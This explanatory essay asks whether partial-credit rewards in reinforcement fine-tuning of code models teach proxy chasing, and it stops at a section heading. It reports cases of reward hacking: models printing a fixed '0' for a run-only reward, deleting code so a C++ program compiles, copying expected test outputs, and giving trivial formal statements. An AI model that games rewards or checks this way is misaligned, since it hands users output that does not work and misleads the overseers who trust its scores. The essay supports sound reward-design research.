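# Does rewarding partial correctness teach models to chase proxies instead of solving tasks?

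## What is partial credit in model training, and what would count as chasing a proxy?

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already write text and code. The model produces several answers to a task, a grader gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, describes this cycle as sample, grade, update. The model has no correct answer to copy and learns only from the scores, so the scoring rule strongly affects what it learns.

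Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can run an answer and check it against tests, which are inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program should print. The strictest scoring rule is a binary reward, which gives 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. Partial credit is any score above zero for an answer that is not fully correct, such as 0.7 for a program that passes seven of ten tests. It gives the model more to learn from, but the worry is that the model will get good at writing partial solutions instead of complete ones. Teachers face a similar choice. Education researchers have found students trying to "maximize partial credit", and some courses use mastery grading instead, which gives credit only for complete or nearly complete solutions and usually allows further attempts.

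### One task, ten tests

Suppose the task is to read a line of whole numbers and print the second-largest value, counting repeated numbers once. For the input 5 9 9 the right answer is 5. There are ten tests, and in three of them the largest number appears more than once. A correct Python program needs two lines:

```
xs = list(map(int, input().split()))
print(sorted(set(xs))[-2])
```

The first line reads the numbers. The second removes duplicates, sorts what is left and prints the second-to-last value. Suppose the model writes a program that doesn't remove duplicates and ends with `print(sorted(xs)[-2])`. For 5 9 9, this prints 9 instead of 5. The program fails the three tests with a repeated maximum and passes the other seven.

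In training, the model writes more than one program per task. The set of attempts it makes at one task in one training step is a rollout group, and the algorithm scores those attempts against each other. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used groups of 16. The number that decides an attempt's fate is its advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the group's average. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a very common algorithm for this work, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

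$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\mu$ the mean score of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Take a group of four programs, only one of them correct. Under a binary reward the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

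Some methods leave out the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped it because a small standard deviation inflates the weight of tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Without it, the advantages in the example are +0.75 and −0.25. RLOO, another algorithm that Li and colleagues tested, subtracts the average score of the other attempts and doesn't divide either. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the average of the other attempts gives the same result as subtracting the average of all attempts, up to a constant factor, so it is the division that changes what training aims at.

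### Five scores for one failed program

A pass-rate reward gives partial credit equal to the share of a task's tests that a program passes. The program that doesn't handle duplicates gets 0.7 under this reward and 0 under a binary reward.

A milestone reward gives partial credit for a precondition of success, such as code that compiles or runs. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write in less common programming languages and tried giving a reward of 0.2 to any program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output. The example program would earn that 0.2, and so would a program that prints 0 whatever the input.

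A similarity reward gives partial credit for how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fix bugs in real software by comparing its proposed code change with the one the developers had accepted. They scored the similarity from 0 to 1 with a text-matching function from Python's standard library, and gave −1 to answers in the wrong format. That function returns 0.96 for the two programs above because their texts differ by only five characters.

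Under a rubric reward, a judge, usually another model, scores the answer against listed criteria. OpenAI's example, for written answers about a company's security policy, uses a scale from 1.0 for a fully correct answer through 0.75 for a mostly correct one down to 0. A rubric for the number task might give a quarter of the credit each for reading the input, sorting the values, handling repeats and printing in the right form. A competent judge would award 0.75 to an answer that met three of the four criteria.

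| Scoring rule | What earns the credit in this example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Passing all ten tests | 0 |
| Pass-rate | Passing seven of the ten tests | 0.7 |
| Milestone | Finishing without an error | 0.2 |
| Similarity | Matching the text of the reference program | 0.96 |
| Rubric | Meeting three of four criteria | 0.75 |

Designers often combine these. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, rising to 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. It then adds 0.4 times the share of tests passed, which gives the example program 0.88. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a system for repairing software, uses a weighted sum of a bonus for passing the whole test suite, the share of previously failing tests that now pass, and the share of previously passing tests that still do. The choice of reward also depends on what a computer can check.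 The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists execution as the main source of reward for turning a description into code, where tests are easy to run, and similarity for describing code in words, where there is nothing to run.

All four kinds of partial credit are proxies, meaning measures that stand in for the real goal but can rise without progress toward it. The example program scores 0.7 and is one small edit from being correct. A program that stored the answers to seven of the tests would also score 0.7, but a programmer would have to throw it away and start again. Li and colleagues found a less contrived case, a brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests but ran out of time when the numbers it was multiplying grew too large.

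### Why designers want it anyway

If all four programs in the earlier group fail instead, their binary scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0. Every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that step. Liu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that can't produce even one correct answer, because there is no signal.

Groups in which every attempt gets the same result are common. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, that chance is about 66% with eight attempts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using the success rates of a fairly small model (Llama-3.1-8B), and calculated that 44% of the problems would yield no training signal at a group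 size of eight. Partial credit can help only when every attempt fails, and the 44% also includes groups in which every attempt succeeds.

Suppose the four failed programs pass 7, 4, 1 and 0 of the ten tests. A pass-rate reward scores them 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the GRPO advantages become +1.46, +0.37, −0.73 and −1.10, which give the model something to learn from. But the algorithm also makes the program that passed seven tests more likely, even though it is wrong, and its advantage is nearly as large as that of the lone correct program earlier (+1.73). Whether this helps depends on whether the wrong program is a step toward a correct one.

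Sijwali and Saha came to partial credit by asking "how does an RL system learn anything when almost nothing passes?" In their benchmark, the best of three models wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time but passed all the tests only 14.3% of the time. About a quarter of the failures printed no output, in some cases because the program computed a value but never printed it. A binary reward gives such a program zero, the same score it gives gibberish.

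OpenAI's *Graders*, a companion guide to the same service, advises customers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", so that the algorithm can detect which changes matter. The next tip warns about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unintended way without doing the task. Both tips are sensible, but they are in tension because a smoother score gives an answer more ways to earn points without being right.

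### Three outcomes, and the signs of proxy chasing

To test whether partial credit does harm, researchers can train copies of the same model on the same tasks with different scoring rules and then compare them all on one measure. The natural choice is the full-pass rate, the share of attempts that pass every test. Researchers should measure it on tasks the models did not practise on, because the goal is transfer, which means success on tasks that differ from those practised.

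A companion measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is fully correct. Researchers estimate it by drawing $n$ programs, counting the number $c$ that pass everything, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 16 programs pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. Pass@1 can rise while pass@4 falls, because a model may become more reliable on tasks it could already solve but stop solving others that it used to solve occasionally.

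In published experiments, models trained with partial credit have produced full solutions less often, about as often, or more often than models trained with a binary reward. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues got a worse model with their 0.2 milestone. *Beyond Binary* (2026) found that rewarding only the share of tests passed did worse than rewarding only the final outcome, especially on harder benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that pass-rate training matched binary training or fell slightly behind, depending on the model. Wei and colleagues' model repaired more bugs when trained with their similarity score than when rewarded only for exact matches.

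Whether partial credit appears to help depends on when and how performance is measured. In the main experiment of Li and colleagues, the pass-rate model was clearly ahead early in training but lost its lead later, so a shorter run would have favoured partial credit. Sijwali and Saha reported a gain from their ladder, but they measured the share of prompts on which a program passed at least one test, and the gain was one prompt out of twenty. Passing one test is itself a form of partial credit, so this measure cannot show that a model has become better at solving the whole task.

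None of these outcomes proves anything about habits. A model may do worse because partial scores add noise to its training, without ever having learned to farm points. To say that it chases the proxy, one needs evidence about how it behaves, and there are three signs to look for:

- The partial score keeps rising while the full-pass rate stalls or falls.
- The model does worse on new tasks than a copy trained with a binary reward.
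- Its answers ignore the problem and contain only what earns the points.

A rising partial score is weak evidence of proxy chasing on its own, since a model that is learning the task also passes seven tests before it passes ten. A gap between the partial score and full correctness that fails to close is stronger evidence. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which is far too long to be a normal stage of learning. Worse performance on new tasks is also ambiguous, because noisy training can cause it. Answers that ignore the problem are the most direct evidence, but somebody has to read the model's output to find them.

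One experiment by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues shows proxy chasing by any reasonable definition, with two of these signs and a weaker form of the other. The partial component of the reward grew faster than the full component, though they do not report that full solutions stalled. The models solved fewer held-out problems than one trained with a binary reward. Many of the programs the researchers inspected were unrelated to the task, and some only printed a fixed string such as "0", which the model had introduced as a "draft" answer.

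Li and colleagues found something different. Their two training rules produced models that solved almost the same set of tasks. The researchers attribute this to updates from partly correct programs pulling in different directions and largely canceling out. In that case partial credit has added little and a designer can drop it with little loss, whereas a model that has learned to print "0" needs more training to remove the behavior. People who argue about partial credit often treat the two findings as one, but partial credit's failure to help is not evidence that the model has learned to exploit the reward.

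## How does partial credit change what a model learns from its failures?

Partial credit ranks failed attempts that a binary reward would score equally, so what the model learns from them depends on which failures score highest.

Suppose the task is to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to a given target. The model writes four programs, and each fails at least one of ten tests. One of them compares every number with every other. This brute-force method works on the eight short lists but runs out of time on the two long ones, since a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion pairs. No small edit will save it because the method itself is too slow. Another program uses the right method, which is to go through the list once while keeping count of the numbers already seen:

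```
seen = Counter()
total = 0
for x in xs[:-1]:
    total += seen[target - x]
    seen[x] += 1
print(total)
```

The bug is `[:-1]`, which makes the loop skip the last number. The program prints a wrong answer whenever that number belongs to a pair, which happens in eight out of ten tests. Deleting those five characters would make the program correct. Of the other two programs, one checks only neighbouring numbers and passes two tests, and the other crashes and passes none.

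### From scores to updates

The pass-rate scores are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.3, so the GRPO advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.0. A binary reward would give no update. The pass-rate update makes the brute-force method more likely and the right method less likely. It also penalizes the program that needs one small repair exactly as much as the one that looks only at neighbours. The slow multiplication program that Li and colleagues found is a real example. It got a larger advantage than a program that passed fewer tests but was closer to a real solution. Their measurements suggest that such conflicts are common.

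Now add a fifth program that is fully correct.

| Program | Tests passed | Pass-rate advantage, four failures only | Pass-rate advantage, with the correct program | Binary advantage, with the correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 8 | +1.67 | +0.93 | −0.50 |
| Right method, small bug | 2 | −0.33 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| Neighbours only | 2 | −0.33 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| Crashes | 0 | −1.00 | −1.13 | −0.50 |
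| Correct | 10 | none | +1.44 | +2.00 |

Under the pass-rate reward, even when the group includes a correct program, the brute-force program's advantage is nearly two thirds as large as the correct one's. It turns negative only when the group's average reward rises above 0.8, which takes eleven correct programs if the group has the same four failures. So the algorithm can keep reinforcing a dead-end approach on a task the model already solves about 70% of the time.

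The binary reward avoids this, but it ignores how close each failure came to being correct. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out that once a group contains a success, all the failures get the same negative advantage. The program that is five characters from correct and the one that crashes both get −0.5.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at how often failures get a positive advantage. They trained models to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct, and scored each verdict on a scale from −2 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right). In one batch from early in training, 18% of all attempts were wrong verdicts with a positive advantage. In one of their examples, the model preferred the wrong solution and scored −1, but the group's average was −1.125, so the attempt's advantage was +0.125.

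Their fix is to compare each attempt with the group's average or with a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher. If the threshold in the pairs task is 0.9 and the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correct program gets +0.1, the brute-force program −0.1 and the right method with the small bug −0.7. No failure is reinforced any more, although the brute-force program is still penalised least. With this change, models trained on coding problems did slightly worse at judging new coding problems (65.5% against 67.1%) and slightly better on maths (61.7% against 60.2%). This is only weak evidence that reinforcing failures harms transfer, because the differences are small and could arise because the fix also shrinks the advantages of correct answers.

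Making partial credit small doesn't limit the damage when every program in the group fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the reduction. If each failure earns only a tenth of its pass rate, the four programs score 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 and 0, but the brute-force program's advantage is still +1.67. The smaller credit makes a difference only once a correct program joins the group and scores 1. The brute-force program's advantage then drops to −0.37.

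RLOO doesn't rescale the scores in this way. With full pass-rate credit and no correct program, RLOO gives the brute-force program +0.67, while with a binary reward it gives a lone success among four programs +1. GRPO gives these two programs nearly the same score, +1.67 and +1.73. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's amplification may be why the pass-rate reward gave a bigger early boost under GRPO than under RLOO.

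If such updates continue, the model may end up writing the brute-force program every time. All four attempts then score 0.8, so every advantage is zero and learning stops, even though no program passes every test. The model can still start learning again if it samples one correct program alongside three brute-force ones, because the advantages are then exactly those that a binary reward would give. But this takes the same lucky success that the model needed at the start, and training has made the right method rarer. That training may still have helped, because the brute-force program reads its input and prints its answer correctly, which a correct program must also do.

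Even without partial credit, a model can learn from a group in which every attempt fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found no signal in 69% of 800 logged groups of four. It tested a rule that doesn't subtract the group's average reward, so failed attempts become less likely even when there is no success to compare them with. With groups of four, accuracy on school maths problems was 73.8% under this rule and 28.4% under the usual one. With groups of eight, the accuracies were closer, at 85.8% and 81.7%. The rule still can't identify the most promising failure, and partial credit is meant to supply that information.

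### When a safe answer beats a real attempt

The same problem appears when a model can choose between a mediocre answer that reliably earns something and an attempt at the full solution that might fail. Suppose the safe answer always earns $c$. A real attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1, or fails and earns $f$ on average. Its expected score is $p + (1-p)f$, which is higher than $c$ only when

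$$p > \frac{c - f}{1 - f}$$

If safe answers score higher on average than real attempts, their average advantage is also higher and they become more common, even if the model never calculates these odds. This holds exactly for algorithms that only subtract the group's average score. Algorithms that also divide by the standard deviation shift the threshold somewhat.

In the pairs task, the brute-force program is the safe answer, with $c = 0.8$. If a failed try at the right method typically passes two tests, $f = 0.2$ and the threshold is $0.6/0.8$, or 75%. A model that succeeds in 60% of its tries at the right method scores $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ on average when it tries, less than the 0.8 it gets for brute force. Training on the pass rate would therefore favour the brute-force program. If the model came to use that program every time, its full-pass rate on this task would fall from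 60% to zero while its average score rose. Under a binary reward, $c$ and $f$ are both zero, so any chance of success makes trying the right method worthwhile.

If any program that finishes without an error earns a milestone reward of 0.2, the safe answer is a program that prints a fixed number. When all failed real attempts crash, $f = 0$ and the threshold is 20%. When they run but print the wrong answer, they also earn 0.2, and the threshold falls to zero because the safe answer is attractive only if a real attempt risks losing the partial credit.

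The size of $f$ matters as much as the size of $c$. If failed attempts at the right method usually passed seven tests instead of two, the threshold in the pairs task would drop from 75% to 33%. Partial credit does the least harm where near misses score nearly as well as safe answers. It is most likely to favour the safe answer on hard tasks, where the chance of success is low, but these are also the tasks where designers most want to use partial credit.

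### The same ideal, a different order below it

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A language model's policy is how likely it is to give each possible answer to each task. If only correct answers earn 1 and all others earn less, the best policy is the same under a binary reward and under partial credit, which is to solve every task every time. A model that could do this would earn less by writing a brute-force program for 0.8.

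Binary and pass-rate rewards rank imperfect models differently. Suppose one model solves half its tasks and passes no tests on the rest, while another solves none but passes eight out of ten tests on every task. Their average binary rewards are 0.5 and 0, but their average pass-rate rewards are 0.5 and 0.8, which puts the model that never solves a task ahead. Models are imperfect throughout training, so this ranking determines the direction training takes.

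In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that if every policy is allowed, including ones that choose at random, this condition holds only when one of the rewards is constant and so gives no guidance, apart from trivial cases where the two rewards rank all policies identically. A pass-rate reward is therefore hackable, as is nearly any other form of partial credit. The proof shows that some change in the model would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but not that training will find that change. The researchers also prove that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies.

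### The bicycle and the potential

Researchers met this problem in simpler settings long before anyone trained language models this way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program would rarely reach a distant goal by chance, so they added a reward for driving towards it, a practice known as reward shaping. They didn't penalise driving away, so the program learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. It collected the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

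In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows how a bonus for progress can reward going back and forth more than reaching the goal. A rider moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per step and earning 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, it can repeat this until it has earned more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

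The paper that the slides explain, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer first gives each state, meaning each situation the learner can be in, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential. Usually this is a guess at how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is then

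$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonus is just the change in potential. If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each position, a step forward earns 2, a step back costs 4 and the round trip costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything. The authors proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can change it, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

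The guarantee works because the bonuses cancel. Over a whole attempt that starts in state $s_0$ and ends after $N$ steps in state $s_N$, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel out. The starting potential is the same whatever the learner does, so it can't change which policy earns the highest total. The final potential can, as Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* with a choice between two end states. One gives a true reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The other gives no true reward and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, and starting from a potential of 0, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so the learner chooses the wrong end state.

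His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, so the learner loses whatever bonus it collected along the way. The bonuses then shift the value of every policy by the same amount. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, this preserves the whole ordering of policies, not just which policy is best. Partial credit on a finished program doesn't preserve that ordering.

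For a language model, the state is the task plus the text written so far, and each new piece of text is an action. The finished answer is the final state. A pass-rate reward is a binary reward plus partial credit for failures, which is 0.8 for the brute-force program. That credit depends on the final state, so it corresponds to $\Phi(s_N)$, which has to be zero. To regain the guarantee, the designer would have to subtract the 0.8 at the end, which would return the program's total to 0. An algorithm like GRPO that gives each answer a single score would then get four zeros and make no update. Potential-based shaping can help only when the algorithm gives credit to separate steps within an attempt.

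*Length Value Model* (2026) makes the same distinction for answer length. A direct penalty on long answers changes the model's objective, whereas a potential based on the predicted remaining length leaves the objective unchanged and spreads the information across the steps of writing.

Partial credit isn't necessarily harmful just because it falls outside the guarantee. The model receives credit for a program's pass rate only once, when the program is finished, so it can't circle for more as the bicycle did. But it may settle for an answer that earns only partial credit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that a milestone bonus the learner can collect only once prevents endless collecting but can still change which attempts the learner prefers. In Grześ's example, the learner prefers the wrong finish because its potential outweighs the real reward. Partial credit below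 1 can never outweigh a certain success, but it can outweigh an uncertain one, as the safe-answer threshold describes.

The guarantee also does not make learning fast or safe. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained a program that sees only its immediate surroundings to reach a goal on the far side of a small grid. In some versions, a line of lava with one gap lay in the way. When they rewarded every step nearer the goal and did not penalize steps away, the program did not learn the task in any of 20 runs. By their calculation, shuttling between two neighbouring squares earned about as much reward as reaching the goal.

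They then used proper potentials, which leave the best policy unchanged. A potential based on walking distance sped up learning in the lava version. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit over no shaping and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. The potentials were negative until an attempt ended, when they became zero. Stepping into lava halfway across therefore brought an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying gained the program nothing over a whole attempt, but early in training it had not yet learned this.

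### Does a higher score mean a closer answer?

Straight-line distance did badly because it ignores obstacles. Similarly, the brute-force program is only two tests short of full marks, but no small change will get it there. How easily a failed program can be fixed depends on the program, but its pass rate also depends on the tests. If most of the tests in the pairs task used long lists in which the last number had no partner, the brute-force program would fail most of them and the one with the small bug would pass most. Their advantages would then swap, even though neither program had changed. The mix of easy and hard tests can therefore determine which method training encourages.

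How often partial scores get this order right depends on the tasks, the tests and the mistakes a particular model makes, so no theorem can settle it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, set up two cases in which the partial score did reflect how close an answer was to correct. In one, a small model had to produce an exact line from a film, which it did about 0.5% of the time before training. A binary reward raised that to 10%. A reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes separating the answer from the target, raised it to nearly 50%. Each corrected character brought the model closer to the full line, so there was no equivalent of the brute-force program to lead it away from the answer.

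The other case was a single mathematics competition problem, which a larger model initially solved 4% of the time. Training with a binary reward raised this to 10%. The researchers then had a judge model give credit for any of five valid parts of the solution, with rewards that rose steeply for later steps, and the success rate reached 92%. Many of the resulting solutions combined partial steps in new ways. The researchers describe the set-up as idealised because focusing on one problem let them build an accurate scoring rule. The result shows that partial credit can work very well when the scores are accurate, but it doesn't show how often designers can score accurately across thousands of problems.

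Even these scores had limits. After the researchers taught the small model the film line, further training with edit distance produced fewer exact matches than further training with a binary reward. They think edit distance gave too little incentive to go from nearly right to exactly right. In the maths experiment, they also gave partial credit to a model they had already trained to avoid the correct solution. Its average score rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. They interpret the rise as a sign that the model was relearning the steps, but a model that had learned only to earn partial credit could have reached the same score.

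## Do models exploit credit for code that merely runs or compiles?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

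DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets in the boat-racing game changed which policy was best, so circling to hit them repeatedly earned more than racing. A model can't repeatedly collect a reward for code that compiles or runs, but if its attempts at a full solution usually fail, it may still score better by aiming only for that reward.

### Printing "0" in Lua

The clearest case is the 0.2 milestone that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming-contest problems in Lua, a scripting language that makes up about 0.5% of a large public collection of code. Training made one pass through 5,369 problems, and the model wrote 32 programs for each. The main run used a binary reward, and two extra runs also gave 0.2 to programs that ran but printed the wrong output.

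The researchers then counted only full solutions on two sets of problems that the model had not practised on: 105 held-out problems from Codeforces, the contest site that supplied the training problems, and a Lua version of LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of contest problems.

| Training | Codeforces, held out | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 11 |
| Binary reward | 24.76 | 23.00 |
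| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.33 | 18.57 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.62 | 20.16 |

On Codeforces, the binary model's score is equivalent to solving 26 of the 105 problems, compared with 14 and 16 for the other two models.

The LiveCodeBench gap is less convincing because 23.00 looks like a lucky run. None of the 15 other runs the researchers list without partial credit reached 22, though some used different group sizes or sampling settings. The two with the same settings as the main model scored 19.87 and 21.58. One of the partial-credit runs falls inside this range and the other just below it, so partial credit may have lowered the score by only a point or two. The Codeforces gap of 9 to 11 points is stronger evidence because it is much wider than the spread on LiveCodeBench between runs without partial credit, although only one such run has a Codeforces score.

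The programs themselves support the same conclusion. Some only printed a fixed string such as "0", and others were empty. The researchers also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, which a model can see in the problem statement. Models then copied the expected outputs into their programs.

The models trained with partial credit still learned a good deal of Lua, since both scored well above the 11% from before training. Their losses were also larger on the problems that most resembled the training set. Simply having learned less about programming would not obviously explain this pattern. Perhaps they had learned to print a fixed string when a prompt looked like a training prompt, but the researchers did not test this.

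The safe-answer threshold suggests why the milestone was attractive. Printing "0" reliably earns a reward of 0.2. If half of all failed attempts crash and the other half print something wrong, a failed attempt earns 0.1 on average, so a real attempt has a higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above about 11%. The untrained model's average on LiveCodeBench was also about 11%, and its chance would have been lower on harder problems. This calculation is only illustrative, because the researchers don't report how often failed Lua programs crashed and the threshold is not exact for GRPO.

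Keeping the credit small gave little protection, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the effect of its size when every real attempt fails. If 8 of the 32 programs print "0" and the rest crash, the eight each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if each had earned a reward of 1. If one of the crashing programs were correct instead, the eight would still get +0.64. Their advantage turns negative only when at least five programs in the group are correct.

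### Compiling by deleting the problem

The Lua models could still earn a full mark for a correct program. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) removed that incentive. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to repair C++ programs that did not compile, and rewarded it only for getting them to compile. One easy way to do this is to delete the lines that cause the error, which also removes whatever those lines were supposed to do.

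To prevent this, their normal reward uses a judge model to compare the repair with the original program. The repair gets 0.5 if the judge finds it is a "genuine fix" that keeps the program's function, and another 0.5 if it also compiles. A repair that isn't a genuine fix gets nothing, even if it compiles. The researchers then varied the size of the reward for the judge's approval.

| Points for a genuine fix | Repairs that compile | Repairs judged genuine |
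|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| 0 | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| 0.5 (normal) | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| 0.9 | 81.1% | 69.4% |

When the model was rewarded for code that compiled but not for genuine fixes, nearly all its repairs compiled and almost none were useful. In 96% of the successful compilations, it had made the program compile by deleting code. Before training, it had produced genuine fixes half the time, so rewarding compilation alone destroyed an ability it already had.

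Under the published formula, a repair earns compilation points only if the judge's score is above zero, so setting that score to zero would leave no reward. The researchers must have rewarded compilation directly in that run. They also don't explain why the model trained with 0.1 did worse than the untrained model on both measures. If the formula held, that reward should have discouraged deletion just as the normal one did, so something else probably went wrong.

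The judge is also imperfect. On 100 repairs, its agreement with a panel of five experts was 0.602, where 1 is perfect, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other (0.592). Small differences in its results are therefore uncertain, but a fall from 49.9% to 0.9% is too large to doubt for this reason.

*FormaRL* (2025) found a similar result in mathematics. It trained models to translate mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can check. To earn the reward, a translation needed valid syntax and a judge model's agreement that the meaning was unchanged. When the meaning check was removed, the model soon gave the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. When only the syntax check was removed, the model copied the original wording into its answer, which kept the meaning but was not a formal translation.

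Rewarding a milestone alone doesn't always end in collapse, though. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two models that draft a whole program and refine it over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. They counted a problem as solved only if three separate attempts all passed. On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder scored 7.3 when rewarded only for valid syntax and 14.9 when rewarded for test results. Dream-Coder did better with the syntax reward, scoring 7.7 compared with 3.6 for the test reward. On easier benchmarks, the two rewards gave scores within three points for both models.

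Neither model learned to write only trivial programs, even though a trivial program would have earned full marks for parsing. This is probably because the models already wrote valid syntax most of the time, so the reward gave them little to learn from. In the C++ experiment, by contrast, more than a third of repairs failed to compile at the start, so the model could earn a lot more reward by deleting code.

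Ouyang and colleagues also tried a more detailed milestone, the score from Pylint, a tool that checks for likely mistakes and poor style without running the program. DiffuCoder did better with this score than with test results on all three benchmarks. The gap was largest on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks (67.1 against 53.9). For Dream-Coder, the differences were under two points. A precondition that is more informative about a program's quality may therefore be a better proxy, but results from two models are limited evidence.

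### Credit for choosing the right columns

A query in SQL, the standard database language, must run and use the right columns before it can return the correct result. *TRUST-SQL* (2026), which trains models to write SQL queries, gives a reward of 1 for a query that returns the correct result and 0.2 for one that runs but returns the wrong result. This is the same credit that went wrong in Lua. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, another SQL system, rewards only correct results. *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports that Arctic's designers avoided partial credit because of unstable training.

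*ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared graded and all-or-nothing credit for choosing columns. A single model, Qwen3-8B, first reads the question and selects columns, then writes a query while seeing only those columns. The query earns credit only if its result is correct.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a selection earns credit only if it exactly matches the set of columns that successful queries for that question have used most often. The graded rule calculates the share of each successful set so far that the selection covers, awards the highest share, and subtracts a penalty for columns that no successful query has used. If a working query needs four columns, a selection with three of them scores 0.75, but the model can't write that query without the fourth.

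To evaluate column selection, the researchers gave the chosen columns to a different, fixed model and counted how many of its queries were correct. They tested the full system on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about realistic databases.

| Credit for column selection | Column selection | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Graded | 62.3 (+0.8) | 62.1 (−1.5) |
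| Exact match | 64.2 (+2.7) | 65.3 (+1.7) |

Graded credit made the model slightly better at selecting columns but worse at the whole task. Chen and colleagues suggest reward hacking, with the model settling for selections that look reasonable but are incomplete. Alternatively, they suggest that column selection may have dominated training at the expense of query writing, since both roles share one set of weights. Graded credit gave the column-selecting role a learning signal on nearly every question, so its updates were around twice as large as those of the query-writing role for much of training.

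They don't show examples of incomplete selections becoming common, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. The graded rule also gives full marks to a selection that includes every column used by any successful query, because that selection covers all the working sets and incurs no penalty. The rule therefore rewards selecting too much as well as too little, and a better graded rule might have done less harm.

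The choice of training questions favoured exact matching. The researchers kept only those on which 2 to 14 of 16 sampled queries were correct, so the model already had some successes to learn from. The differences are also small, since 1.5 points on BIRD is 23 questions. This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the Lua programs that printed "0", but it shows that improving a precondition doesn't necessarily improve the result.

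### The case for paying anyway

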